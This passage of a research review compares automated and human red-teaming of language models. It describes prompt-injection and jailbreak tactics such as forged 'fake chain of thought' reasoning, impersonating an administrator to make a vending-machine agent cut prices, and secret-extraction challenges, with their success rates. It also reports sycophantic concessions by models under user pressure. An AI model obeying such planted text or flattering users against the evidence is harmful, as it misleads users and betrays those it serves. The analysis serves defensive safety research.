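Training the targets should help here, because a strategy stops earning reward once the target learns to resist it, even if it is the attacker's favourite. OpenAI tracked one attacker's success against a particular target over a long run. Success dipped whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker moved to another. In a separate comparison on one type of task, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target, old or new. The attacker could have improved this way by keeping its old tactics while learning new ones, or by dropping them all for a single stronger one.

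OpenAI says that its researchers read GPT-Red's attacks and found them strongly diverse, even within a single exercise, but it doesn't report a count of tactics or any other measure. The appendix to *GPT-Red* includes eight examples, which OpenAI describes as random. At least three contain text made to look like the target's reasoning, and another describes a made-up technical fault and supplies a harmful fix. That is a fairly narrow range of tactics for eight different goals, though the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

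### GPT-Red and the human competitors

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of an earlier public competition in which people attacked many of the same kinds of agent. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition in late 2025 with support from OpenAI, other developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

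In each scenario, competitors had one place to plant text and one harmful action to make the agent take. They could read the conversation so far and knew which action would count. The attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model graded the final answer. Competitors could test an attack as often as they liked before submitting it. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

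OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios on its own systems, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. In its announcement, the company reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. According to the paper, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and better when it could query the target, but GPT-Red did better still.

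The 13% is hard to reconcile with the competition's results. Competitors found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%, which was the lowest share for any model, including GPT-5.1. OpenAI's figure must therefore measure something other than whether any competitor succeeded, or cover a different selection of scenarios. It may be the average success rate of individual human attacks, since the paper refers to averages. If so, OpenAI is comparing single human attacks with the result of a long search by GPT-Red, and competitors collectively did much better than 13%.

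The conditions also favoured GPT-Red. The competition included GPT-5.1 only in its last stage, and competitors saw the models under random aliases and chose how to divide their effort among them. GPT-Red had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, which probably included GPT-5.1 or close relatives of it. An 84% success rate is still impressive, and a developer who wants to know whether a given agent will fail in a given scenario has good reason to use GPT-Red.

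The number of scenarios an attacker breaks doesn't show which tactics it used. OpenAI warns in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may find situations or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. People still find attacks that it misses, MIT Technology Review reports, and it is weaker at attacks that need a conversation or an image. OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asks for every variation. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, called it "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered". That persistence could explain much of its success without any new tactics.

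The competition produced a list of attack strategies that could settle part of this question. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each submission, grouped more than 150,000 of these descriptions by similarity, and reduced the groups to 27 strategies, with people checking the final list. Because the list came from actual attacks, it includes strategies that older lists leave out. The private redefinition of "excellent" in the poem example would come under "redefine real words". Competitors tried that strategy about 34,000 times, and only 1.9% of those attempts succeeded.

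The GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI has described in any detail fit this list quite well. GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an AI system that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation, then got the real system to cut prices and cancel another customer's order by posing as a trusted administrator. The result against a working product was new, but impersonating an authority was among the most common strategies in the competition, with about 111,000 attempts. The invented technical fault is also on the list. OpenAI could run the same labelling procedure on a large sample of GPT-Red's attacks and have people read those that didn't fit any of the 27 strategies. This would cost very little compared with the training run, and it would test novelty much better than the success rate does.

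### The attack that imitates reasoning

OpenAI's strongest claim to a new tactic is an attack it calls a "fake chain of thought." The attack plants text that resembles the target's own step-by-step reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusions as ones it has already reached.

Early attackers mostly tried fake system messages or blunt commands to ignore previous instructions, and the targets learned to resist them. Imitated reasoning appeared afterwards, fairly late in training, and tended to be stronger and more complex. This order suggests that pressure from improving targets helped the attacker develop it, though OpenAI doesn't report how many runs showed the same order.

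*GPT-Red* calls this attack independently novel and acknowledges concurrent work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Ye and Cui had used the same idea in a prize-winning entry to a competition that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find weaknesses in its open model gpt-oss-20b. Another prize-winner, ndurner, named it as a favourite in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. After MIT Technology Review published its article on GPT-Red, Ye's team contacted the magazine. OpenAI then added the reference to its paper and said that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first wrote about theirs, though OpenAI is the only source for that order of events.

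Ye and colleagues tested the attack on six OpenAI models. Harmful requests sent directly or with standard jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. With forged reasoning added, success averaged about 60%, exceeding 80% for the weaker models and ranging from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 family. When agents read a web page containing planted instructions, forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

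They also tested whether the forged text succeeded because of its argument. Absurd justifications worked about as often as sensible ones, 60% against 63%. But when another model reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument and removing the resemblance to the target's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. The attack therefore relies on the style of the text more than on giving the target a good reason, which makes it hard to classify with any method that separates tactics from wording. An analyst who summarised each attack by its argument would have put the original and reworded forgeries in the same category.

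Whether the tactic was new depends on what it is compared with. The paper mentions no starting list of tactics, so GPT-Red probably wasn't given this one. However, GPT-Red was a model that reasons in writing, from the same family as its targets. It could imitate their reasoning convincingly without any outside example, and only had to discover that putting such text in an attack was useful.

The claim is weaker relative to published attacks. In February 2025, *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already described a way to hijack models' reasoning about safety. The method alters reasoning that a model has produced and puts it back into the user's request, as a later revision of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. It reduced refusals from 98% to under 2% on models from several companies. H-CoT is meant to elicit forbidden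 content, whereas OpenAI's main example plants text in a search result to make an agent leak data. The central idea of giving a model doctored reasoning had already been published, though moving an idea from one setting to the other can take ingenuity.

People also used the tactic in the late-2025 competition, where Dziemian and colleagues found "Fake Chain of Thought" in 13,878 attempts. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies, at 4.3%, but the lead means little because the runner-up had 4.1% and an average attempt combined four strategies. Most of the targets had their reasoning switched off, which may have made the tactic look weaker than it is. Some competitors may have read about Ye and Cui's entry, so we can't tell from these attempts how many people thought of the tactic themselves. The chat logs that WildTeaming used don't help, because they predate the wide use of models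 that reason in writing.

In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the imitated-reasoning attacks, while GPT-5.6, after training on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. Such a large improvement suggests that GPT-5.1's training data included few or no attacks of this kind, so the claim of novelty is strongest when the attacks are compared with the target's training data.

It is less clear whether the attack begins a new family. Dziemian and colleagues list it separately from fake system messages, fake conversation history and forged tool output, but in all four the attacker passes off its own text as coming from a source that the target trusts more. Ye and colleagues offer some evidence for grouping them. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributes a piece of text to. Text written like reasoning registered as the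 model's own reasoning about 85% of the time, even when it was labelled as a user's. Text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output was also mostly misattributed. If one weakness explains all these attacks, imitated reasoning is a new addition to an existing family. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) instead treats it as a separate family, testing 25 variants and dividing them into social and technical kinds.

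This is still the best-documented case of a trained attacker finding a tactic that few people had written about. But several groups of people had much the same idea within about a year, soon after models began to reason in writing, which suggests that anyone who studied the new models closely could easily have found it. GPT-Red may have been early, though there's no sign that it found something people would have missed.

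### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then tested how well the model resisted other attacks. A model that resisted tactics absent from its training would be much safer than one that resisted only reworded versions of its training attacks. The tests OpenAI reports differ in who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could adapt them to GPT-5.6. In the direct injections below, a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

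| Test | Attacks by | Adapted to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, task sets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | Apparently not | Resisted over 50%, and up to 89% |
| Direct injections with imitated reasoning | A related OpenAI attacker | No | Resisted 95.9% |
| Scenarios from the 2025 competition | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | No | Resisted all, after correcting one grading error |

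The results depend heavily on which attacks OpenAI selected. According to the announcement of *GPT-Red*, GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. MIT Technology Review reports that when OpenAI tried some of the strongest attacks, more than 90% worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. These figures show improvement or strong resistance, but none is a general failure rate for the model.

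The held-out tests in the first row come closest to measuring resistance to something unseen. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 still resisted most of the attacks, so the training carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar work.

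However, GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing. If it relies on a few tactics, these will appear in both sets, and GPT-5.6 can do well by recognising them in new settings. A caption in *GPT-Red* says that OpenAI held out whole "classes of previously successful attacks", but the paper describes splits by strength, task set and area of work, and none by tactic. The split by strength may have separated some tactics by accident, since attacks with imitated reasoning tended to be stronger than simpler ones and more of them may have landed in the test half. Without labels for the attacks, there's no way to tell how often this happened.

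The direct injections have a similar problem, because five of the six sets of attacks in OpenAI's main comparison came from its own attackers. The sixth, TensorTrust, came from an online game in which people tried to get past a model's password protection. The imitated-reasoning set came from an attacker trained in a separate run from GPT-Red, but GPT-Red used the same tactic. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is therefore evidence that a developer can train a model to resist a tactic the developer already knows about.

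Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model might resist a planted instruction. It might recognise that the text came from a web page and has no authority, and should then resist new tactics too. Or it might recognise a familiar kind of attack, in which case a sufficiently different one could succeed. They think current defences rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks. GPT-5.6's results are compatible with either explanation.

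OpenAI could distinguish them by removing every attack that uses fake reasoning from the training set, training a model on the rest, and testing that model on the removed attacks. If resistance rose almost as much as it did for GPT-5.6, the model would have learned something that applies beyond the tactics it had seen. Removing all the attacks that impersonate a trusted source would be a better test, because practice with fake system messages might prepare a model for fake reasoning.

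The repeated competition is a harder test in one respect, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts what seems to be the same figure at about 3.8%, and notes that many attacks would still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. They probably aren't independent, since attacks may succeed easily in some scenarios and never in others. OpenAI also switched off the extra safeguards it uses in real products, so actual attackers should do worse. But the attacker was again GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks, so the low score could mean either that GPT-5.6 has become robust in general or that it has learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red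 tends to use.

The human attacks avoid that problem, since GPT-Red didn't write them. OpenAI lists them as held out from training, and GPT-5.6 resisted every one. But several of their tactics were familiar from GPT-Red's own attacks, including the one with the highest success rate in the competition. Competitors had also written the attacks for older models, and no one revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 replied.

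OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 include an automated attacker that adapts and attacks that people wrote, but no people adapting their attacks to the new model. Claude Opus 4.5's results in the same competition show how much that can matter. People who could try their attacks on it and revise them broke it in 35% of the scenarios. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, most of them found against other models, only 2.5% worked on it.

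## Human and automated attackers tested on the same targets

GPT-Red did far better than people in OpenAI's comparison, though the conditions favoured it. Two studies from 2025 also tested people and programs on the same targets, with conflicting results. In one, people collectively succeeded against every target, while an automated search did not. In the other, people who used scripts succeeded more often than people who typed their attacks by hand. Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different definitions of success.

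### A crowd and a single search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection in which an agent does simulated office tasks. The automated attacker kept a pool of messages. One language model rewrote the promising ones, and another criticised and scored the results. The attacker could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online competition for cash prizes.

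The search and the competition overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

Nasr and colleagues give several reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this gap. Open competitions attract experts, beginners and people who submit the same thing over and over, so an average over all participants would understate what a good attacker can do. Each attempt also takes a program much less time than it takes a person. A program may need far more attempts and still finish sooner, so the result depends on whether the comparison counts attempts or hours.

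The crowd also had many more chances, since up to a few hundred people attacked each scenario independently while the search ran once. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so several runs would probably have covered more scenarios. Letting a single run continue would have helped less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Even this comparison is rough, since people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

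Most human submissions failed. The competition covered 30 pairings of a defence with a model, and in half of them fewer than 3% of submissions succeeded.

### People who wrote scripts

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking AI systems. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the site. The data cover 30 challenges over 400 days, ending in March 2025. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a secret string out of a model instructed to protect it.

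Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand. In these figures, all of a user's attempts at one challenge count as a single case. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |
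| Manual work only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |

"Automation" here means any use of a script. Some scripts adapted to the target's replies, but a loop that tries a thousand small variations of one message also counts. A person still wrote the script and decided what it should vary, so the comparison is mostly between people with and without a tool.

The result also depends on how the researchers identified automation. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to sort less obvious cases. Someone who gave up after five messages therefore counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. Users who write scripts are probably also more skilled and determined than casual visitors, and 41% of all users never solved any challenge.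 But people seldom bother to script a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so the manual successes include some easy ones.

Automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual ones on 25 of the 30 challenges. Mulla and colleagues say automation did best on challenges that called for systematic search or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on those that called for creative reasoning. Their example of systematic search is a challenge in which a chatbot guards a hidden database table. One script got the contents on its 614th attempt, using a small variation on its earlier attempts, and nobody solved that challenge by hand alone.

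The paper's example of human creativity is a user who turned the request into a word game and got the secret in only 12 attempts. But every user who automated that challenge solved it, compared with 71% of those who worked by hand. The example shows that a person can find a solution quickly, but it doesn't show that people did better on that kind of challenge. The evidence from the five challenges where manual users succeeded more often is also weak. On one of them, 41% of manual users succeeded compared with 25% of automated ones, but the automated group had only about four users.

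Another of the paper's results makes the division between systematic machines and creative people look even weaker. When users automated the kinds of creative prompting that people usually do by hand, their success rate was 37 percentage points higher. A script can send many versions of a creative idea, whether a person or a machine came up with it.

### How a group can succeed where its members mostly fail

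The two studies' results are compatible, because a group can succeed on every target even if its members do badly on average. Suppose ten models have each refused to write the flattering note about the weak poem, and five people try to get them to write it. One person cites the professor of ethics, which works on two models. Another mentions the deadline, which works on two others. The other three each have an appeal that works on a different pair. Each person succeeds with 20% of the models, but the group succeeds with all ten. An automated attacker that gets the note from seven models does much better than any of these people but worse than the group.

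A large crowd doesn't need such a neat division of labour. If each submission has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability that at least one of $n$ submissions succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a 3% chance per submission, a hundred submissions give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a program. If each run has an independent 70% chance of success on each model, at least one of three runs will succeed on a given model 97% of the time. But if the program always fails on the same three models, running it again won't help. Five people with different habits may well gain more from pooling their results than one program would from five runs, although the variation that Nasr and colleagues saw between runs suggests that their search would have gained something from more runs.

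A group of attackers can also consist of different programs. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) ran six automated methods, including PAIR, on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, against versions of Llama 3 8B with different published defences. Experienced testers at the data company Scale AI attacked the same models. Up to three testers tried each request independently, and each had 30 minutes. The table shows the share of the 240 requests on which an attack succeeded.

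| Defence | Average of the six methods | At least one of the six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 2% | 8% | 52% |
| LAT | 2% | 10% | 75% |
| DERTA | 28% | 68% | 88% |

Against DERTA, the best single automated method succeeded on 35% of requests, and pooling all six methods nearly doubled that rate. The human attackers' success rate was 53 percentage points higher than the best single method's and 20 points higher than the pooled rate.

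People still did better against all three defences, but they could hold a conversation, while each automated method had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating the figures as a direct comparison between people and machines. The automated methods also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer automated attackers can hold conversations too.

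None of these success rates measures whether a tactic is new. In the poem example, the group could have succeeded with five appeals that are all on Zeng and colleagues' list, and the automated attacker could have got its seven notes by rewording the appeal to the professor. If another attacker got the note from only one model, by agreeing that "excellent" would mean "unfinished", it would have the lowest success rate, 10%, even though it used the only tactic that isn't on the list.

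Nasr and colleagues base their account of tactics on looking through the attacks. Without specific guidance, their search produced attacks that used encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and disguises such as fake system logs. "At a glance", they noticed no completely new strategy, meaning one that appeared neither in the literature nor on the internet. They know the field well, so their observation is useful, but a quick look could miss an unfamiliar tactic inside a familiar format.

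### What a list of human tactics looks like

To tell whether a human or automated attacker used a new tactic, researchers need a record of the tactics people already use. Two datasets from 2024 show how much these records can differ.

*WildTeaming at Scale* has the larger record of human tactics, with 5,688 clusters drawn from ordinary users' chats. The researchers first read about 200 prompts and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 started from this list, added tactics where the list seemed incomplete, and produced 105,438 labels, which the researchers then merged into the clusters. The record is therefore partly GPT-4's description of what people did.

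It also leaves out tactics that build up over several turns, because the researchers used only conversations with a single user message. They started from conversations that a moderation program had flagged, and kept a prompt only if it drew a harmful reply from a model with light safety training. A tactic that people tried without success would be missing, and an automated attacker that later made it work would appear to have invented it.

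The list seems far from complete, even for single messages. One chat log contained 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903. If the combined total of 5,688 comes from merging these two lists, they have only about 740 clusters in common. Most clusters in each log would then be missing from the other, so a third log would probably add many more. Some of this difference must come from GPT-4 describing similar tactics in different ways.

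The comparison depends a good deal on which human sample is used. Besides the chat logs, WildTeaming applied its procedure to smaller collections of jailbreak templates. The DAN collection had 510 clusters in 666 prompts, which suggests much more variety than PAIR's 162 clusters in 400 messages. The TrustLLM collection had only 280 clusters in 1,400 prompts, which is fewer per prompt than PAIR.

The procedure found 118 clusters in 398 attacks written by Zeng and colleagues' method, which uses a list of 40 persuasion techniques. The model that wrote the attacks may have added tactics that weren't on the list, but the procedure may also have split single techniques into several clusters. These counts are therefore better for comparing samples than for estimating how many tactics exist.

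Li and colleagues used a list of only seven tactics, which Scale AI's testers had developed during commercial work. These include direct requests, hiding the request among harmless material, asking for a particular output format, and leading up to the request over several innocent turns. The researchers released 537 successful conversations, each labelled with the single tactic that the tester considered most important. One of the seven, "request framing", covers fictional, urgent and emotional scenarios, so the deadline and the professor in the poem example would probably both count as request framing.

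This dataset includes the conversations that WildTeaming left out, but it covers a small group of professionals and, again, only their successes. The researchers also removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security before releasing it. Whether an attacker looks inventive might therefore depend on which dataset it is compared with.

A direct test of novelty would compare automated attacks with a list of human tactics and count those that don't match. None of the studies described so far does this. WildTeaming comes close, because it applied the same labelling procedure to human and automated attacks, but its published counts don't show how many clusters they share. If all 162 of PAIR's clusters also appear in the human list, PAIR added nothing new to it. People could read any that are missing and decide which are new tactics and which are odd descriptions of familiar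 ones. The researchers had already defined every cluster, which was most of the work needed for this comparison.

### How instructions shape the tactics

People and programs also work from different instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual and 190 automated exercises. They found that instructions for people tend to be long and to focus on a particular area of harm. These instructions usually begin with the aim of the exercise, may suggest strategies, and often list what testers must not do.

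Instructions for automated attackers vary more in length than those for people. Perez and colleagues used the opening of a numbered list, while PAIR's instructions run to more than 500 words. The instructions typically give the attacker a role, say that no ethical limits apply, and specify the output format. Many automated attackers also receive a score after each attempt, while people usually have their work assessed after they finish.

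Some of these instructions directly restrict tactics. In one exercise for human testers, the organisers limited messages to 30 words, which ruled out long stories, and asked testers to avoid clearly offensive language. In another, the organisers handed out cards with suggested strategies, including a form of role play. If many of those testers used role play, this would be poor evidence that they would have thought of it on their own.

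Prizes can have a similar effect. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful message in each challenge of their competition and subtracted a message's length from its score. They hoped this would encourage innovation. It may have, but it also gave people a reason to trim messages that already worked and penalised tactics that need a long set-up. Their automated search had no such incentive, so differences between the human and automated attacks could partly reflect the prizes.

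Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions using only machines. They adapted the instructions from five exercises for people to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each version, refined them with PAIR, and sent them to five open models.

When the instructions included examples, 21.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Attempts succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The pattern was the same with a stronger attacker. However, only two of the five original sets of instructions included examples, and those two differed from the others in many ways, so the examples may not explain the higher success rate. The experiment also doesn't show how people would have responded to the same changes.

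The evidence that instructions change tactics is weaker than the evidence that they change success rates. Feffer and colleagues print seven attacks to illustrate how different instructions lead to different content. In two of them, aimed at the same kind of harm, the attacker tells the target to act as a community moderator under one set of instructions and as a therapist under another. But all seven attacks begin by giving the target a role, so the instructions changed the role and the scenario but not the tactic family.

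PAIR may be responsible for this. Its usual instructions suggest role play, among other approaches, and the researchers used PAIR to refine every attack. If so, the attacker's tactics did come from human instructions, but from PAIR's, which the experiment kept constant. Testing this would require changing those instructions and labelling the tactics in a large sample of the results.

To compare inventiveness fairly, researchers would need to give people and programs the same instructions, without suggesting strategies or rewarding brevity. The users in WildTeaming's chat logs had no instructions from researchers, so their tactics are a better guide to what people come up with themselves, although many users had presumably copied jailbreaks they found online.

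### People repeat themselves too

Human attackers often fail to vary their tactics too, so narrowing is not a weakness peculiar to machines. In the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 41% of attempts used the familiar tactic of impersonating an authority, though many attempts also used other strategies.

A few people can also dominate a dataset. One Crucible user made 37,698 attempts, or 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. A list of human tactics weighted by how often each appeared in those attempts would mostly reflect the habits of the busiest users. It would also favour whatever people tried on one very difficult challenge, which accounted for a quarter of all attempts.

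Scale AI's testers described their habits in a survey that Li and colleagues published. One called a particular trick the "workhorse" of the project and reported using it "anywhere I can". Another had come to rely on a certain style of input. A third saw little difference between their tactics on one model and on others. The survey was optional and drew few answers, so it can't show how common such habits are. But the habits described are much like those of an automated attacker that keeps sending what has already earned a reward.

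The testers also changed their approach. When a favourite trick hardly worked on a new model, one tester had to look for something else, much as OpenAI's attacker did during self-play. Another reported inventing a "new tactic" of showing the target a fake scholarly article written by a second language model, though appealing to false authority is an old technique.

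## Simulated users who press a model to give up its position

Most of the attacks described so far aimed for a concrete result, such as forbidden instructions, a secret string or a deleted folder. In the poem example, a successful attack would instead make the model abandon its own judgement and its commitment to honesty. Researchers usually call this failure sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the evidence supports. They test for it with simulated users, which are language models, or sometimes scripts, that play a person talking to the target.

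### Telling persuasion from surrender

Unlike deleting a folder, giving up a position can happen by degrees. The model might praise one line of the poem that it doesn't like, write a note vague enough for the friend to take as praise, or call the whole poem excellent. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores this on a four-point scale, where 1 is a pass. For any other reply, the judge finds the sentence that most favours the user and considers what would happen without it. The score is 2 if the recommendation would stay the same and 3 if the reader would come away with a different conclusion. It is 4 if the claim that favours the user is the main point of the reply or returns after further pushing.

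Concessions can also be temporary. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four-turn conversations. When GPT-5.6 Luna conceded at the second or third turn, it had withdrawn the concession by the fourth in 56.5% of conversations where the user's mood changed and 37.8% of the others. Across all models, only 23% of withdrawals on questions with a correct answer restored that answer. Because models withdraw some concessions, the measured rate depends on when it is measured. Models endorsed the user's claim in 13.2% of conversations at the last turn, but in 16.5% at some point after the user began pushing.

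Sometimes the model should give way. If it calls a poem clumsy and the user then shows that the poem is a deliberate parody of bad verse, the model ought to reconsider, and a judge shouldn't count this as a successful attack. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore have separate rules for pressure and evidence. A model should hold a supported position against insistence, distress and appeals to status, but revise it when the user supplies relevant facts or reasoning.

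A judge that checks only for changes of position can't apply this distinction. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence, and scored them with the method of an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, which counts any change of side as a flip. Of the 25 conversations with a flip, their own judge found nothing wrong in 14. Of the 30 without one, it found failures in nine, because the target had accommodated the user without changing sides. This comparison depends on their judge being right, and SYCON Bench wasn't designed for these scenarios. But their judge agrees with human labels about as well as people agree with each other.

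The distinction matters more if a judge's score guides an adaptive attacker. An attacker rewarded for every change of position would score as well by correcting the target's mistakes as by wearing it down, so it might just learn to argue well.

### How much the simulated user decides

Four teams besides Pulipaka and colleagues give the simulated user different amounts of freedom. Yang and colleagues write every message in advance. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a persona and a schedule of rising emotion. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user a hidden goal of making the target fail. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) searches for the most damaging behaviour that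 is still plausible for a user.

| Study | Fixed in advance | Left open | Targets | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Every message | Nothing | Eight models, two of them also with maximum reasoning | Four exchanges |
| Deng and colleagues | Persona and emotional schedule | Wording and arguments | Mainstream chatbots | Five phases |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Facts, and a plan for each message | Wording and reactions | Eight models | Five exchanges |
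| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Persona, goals, and aims for certain turns | Wording, and what happens between those turns | Ten models | Six turns |
| Sharma and colleagues | Task and plausibility rule | Tactics | Three agents in the main comparison | Depends on the task |

### Thirteen scripted conditions

Yang and colleagues asked each model 200 questions. The simulated user gave no opinion in the first message, then pushed a particular answer in the next three, more directly each time. When a question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one, so giving way was a mistake.

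In one condition, the user only repeated the claim. In the other twelve, the user added a sentence before each push. Eight of these used a fallacy. In seven, the user claimed expertise, said everyone else agreed, offered a false choice between agreeing and not caring, argued that the claim must be true because the consequences would be bad if it were false, treated the claim as already settled, cited time already spent acting on it, or pretended that the model had agreed earlier. The eighth combined claimed expertise with the false choice. The remaining four conditions used emotion: steady joy, steady despair, a change from joy to despair, and a change from anxiety to relief.

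Adding a fallacy or emotion did not help overall. When the model hadn't endorsed the claim at the first turn, it endorsed it at the last turn in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with a fallacy and 13.2% with emotion. Claiming that everyone else agreed worked most often, at 17.4%, and presenting a false choice worked least often, at 9.1%.

The kind of question mattered far more than the type of pressure. Models gave way on 1.3% of well-known facts, 29.7% of hard logic puzzles and 77.0% of personal choices. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict concessions. Its fit was 0.523, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average. Removing the kind of question lowered the fit by 0.485, removing the identity of the target lowered it by 0.139, and removing the type of pressure lowered it by 0.009.

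The experiment shows that several stock appeals add little to the effect of insistence, but it provides little evidence about other tactics. It tested single sentences added to a demand that was the same in every condition, and none of them gave a reason that bore on the question. A user who went through a puzzle's clues and made a subtle error might do much better than one who claimed twenty years of expertise.

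One of the emotional conditions suggests that the order of appeals can matter. When the user switched from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of personal choices fell from 85% to 30% in one turn. With a user who had despaired all along, it was 72% at the same turn. A list with a single entry for despair would miss this difference. However, the change of mood made the model firmer, and the figures come from only 14 to 24 conversations per condition.

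In many of the concessions, the model also wasn't giving up a position it held. On the hard puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't reliably solve, but only 3.5% about puzzles they could. A model without its own answer was mostly deferring to a user who sounded sure. Yang and colleagues retested two models with maximum reasoning, and neither gave way on a puzzle or a set of equations. The personal choices include whether to take a warm bath or a slow walk, and changing a recommendation on that question hardly amounts to abandoning a value.

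Developers usually train models to stay neutral on contested political questions. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%. Because these rates differ so widely, an attacker's success on such questions may depend more on which model it targets than on its skill.

### Personas, schedules and hidden goals

Deng and colleagues used a language model to extract personas from 298 conversations about ethically difficult situations. Each persona has a background, an emotional vocabulary, habits such as hostility or avoidance, an attitude toward the assistant, a stance on responsibility, and a goal, such as easing guilt or justifying inaction.

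The schedule divides a conversation into five phases. The user first raises the situation tentatively, then judges others and distances himself from responsibility, expresses blame or frustration, challenges the assistant directly, and finally restates his view as settled. The phase depends on the turn number divided by the total number of turns. In a ten-turn conversation, the opening phase would last one turn, the middle three phases two turns each, and the final phase three turns.

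Deng and colleagues added the schedule because, in pilot studies without it, some simulated users turned hostile immediately and others stayed emotionally flat. These users had only a persona to follow, and the extra freedom didn't lead them to build up pressure gradually, so the researchers had to supply that tactic.

The chatbots generally stayed safe and polite but struggled to combine sympathy with ethical guidance, and they failed more often as the emotion rose. Deng and colleagues sort the failures into three groups: misjudging the user's feelings, guiding the user poorly on the ethical question, and sacrificing either sympathy or responsibility for the other. Only some of these count as giving up a position, since a chatbot that lectures the user rigidly has kept its position. The schedule also makes emotion rise with the turn number, so this pattern alone doesn't show how much of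 the increase in failures came from emotion and how much from the longer conversation.

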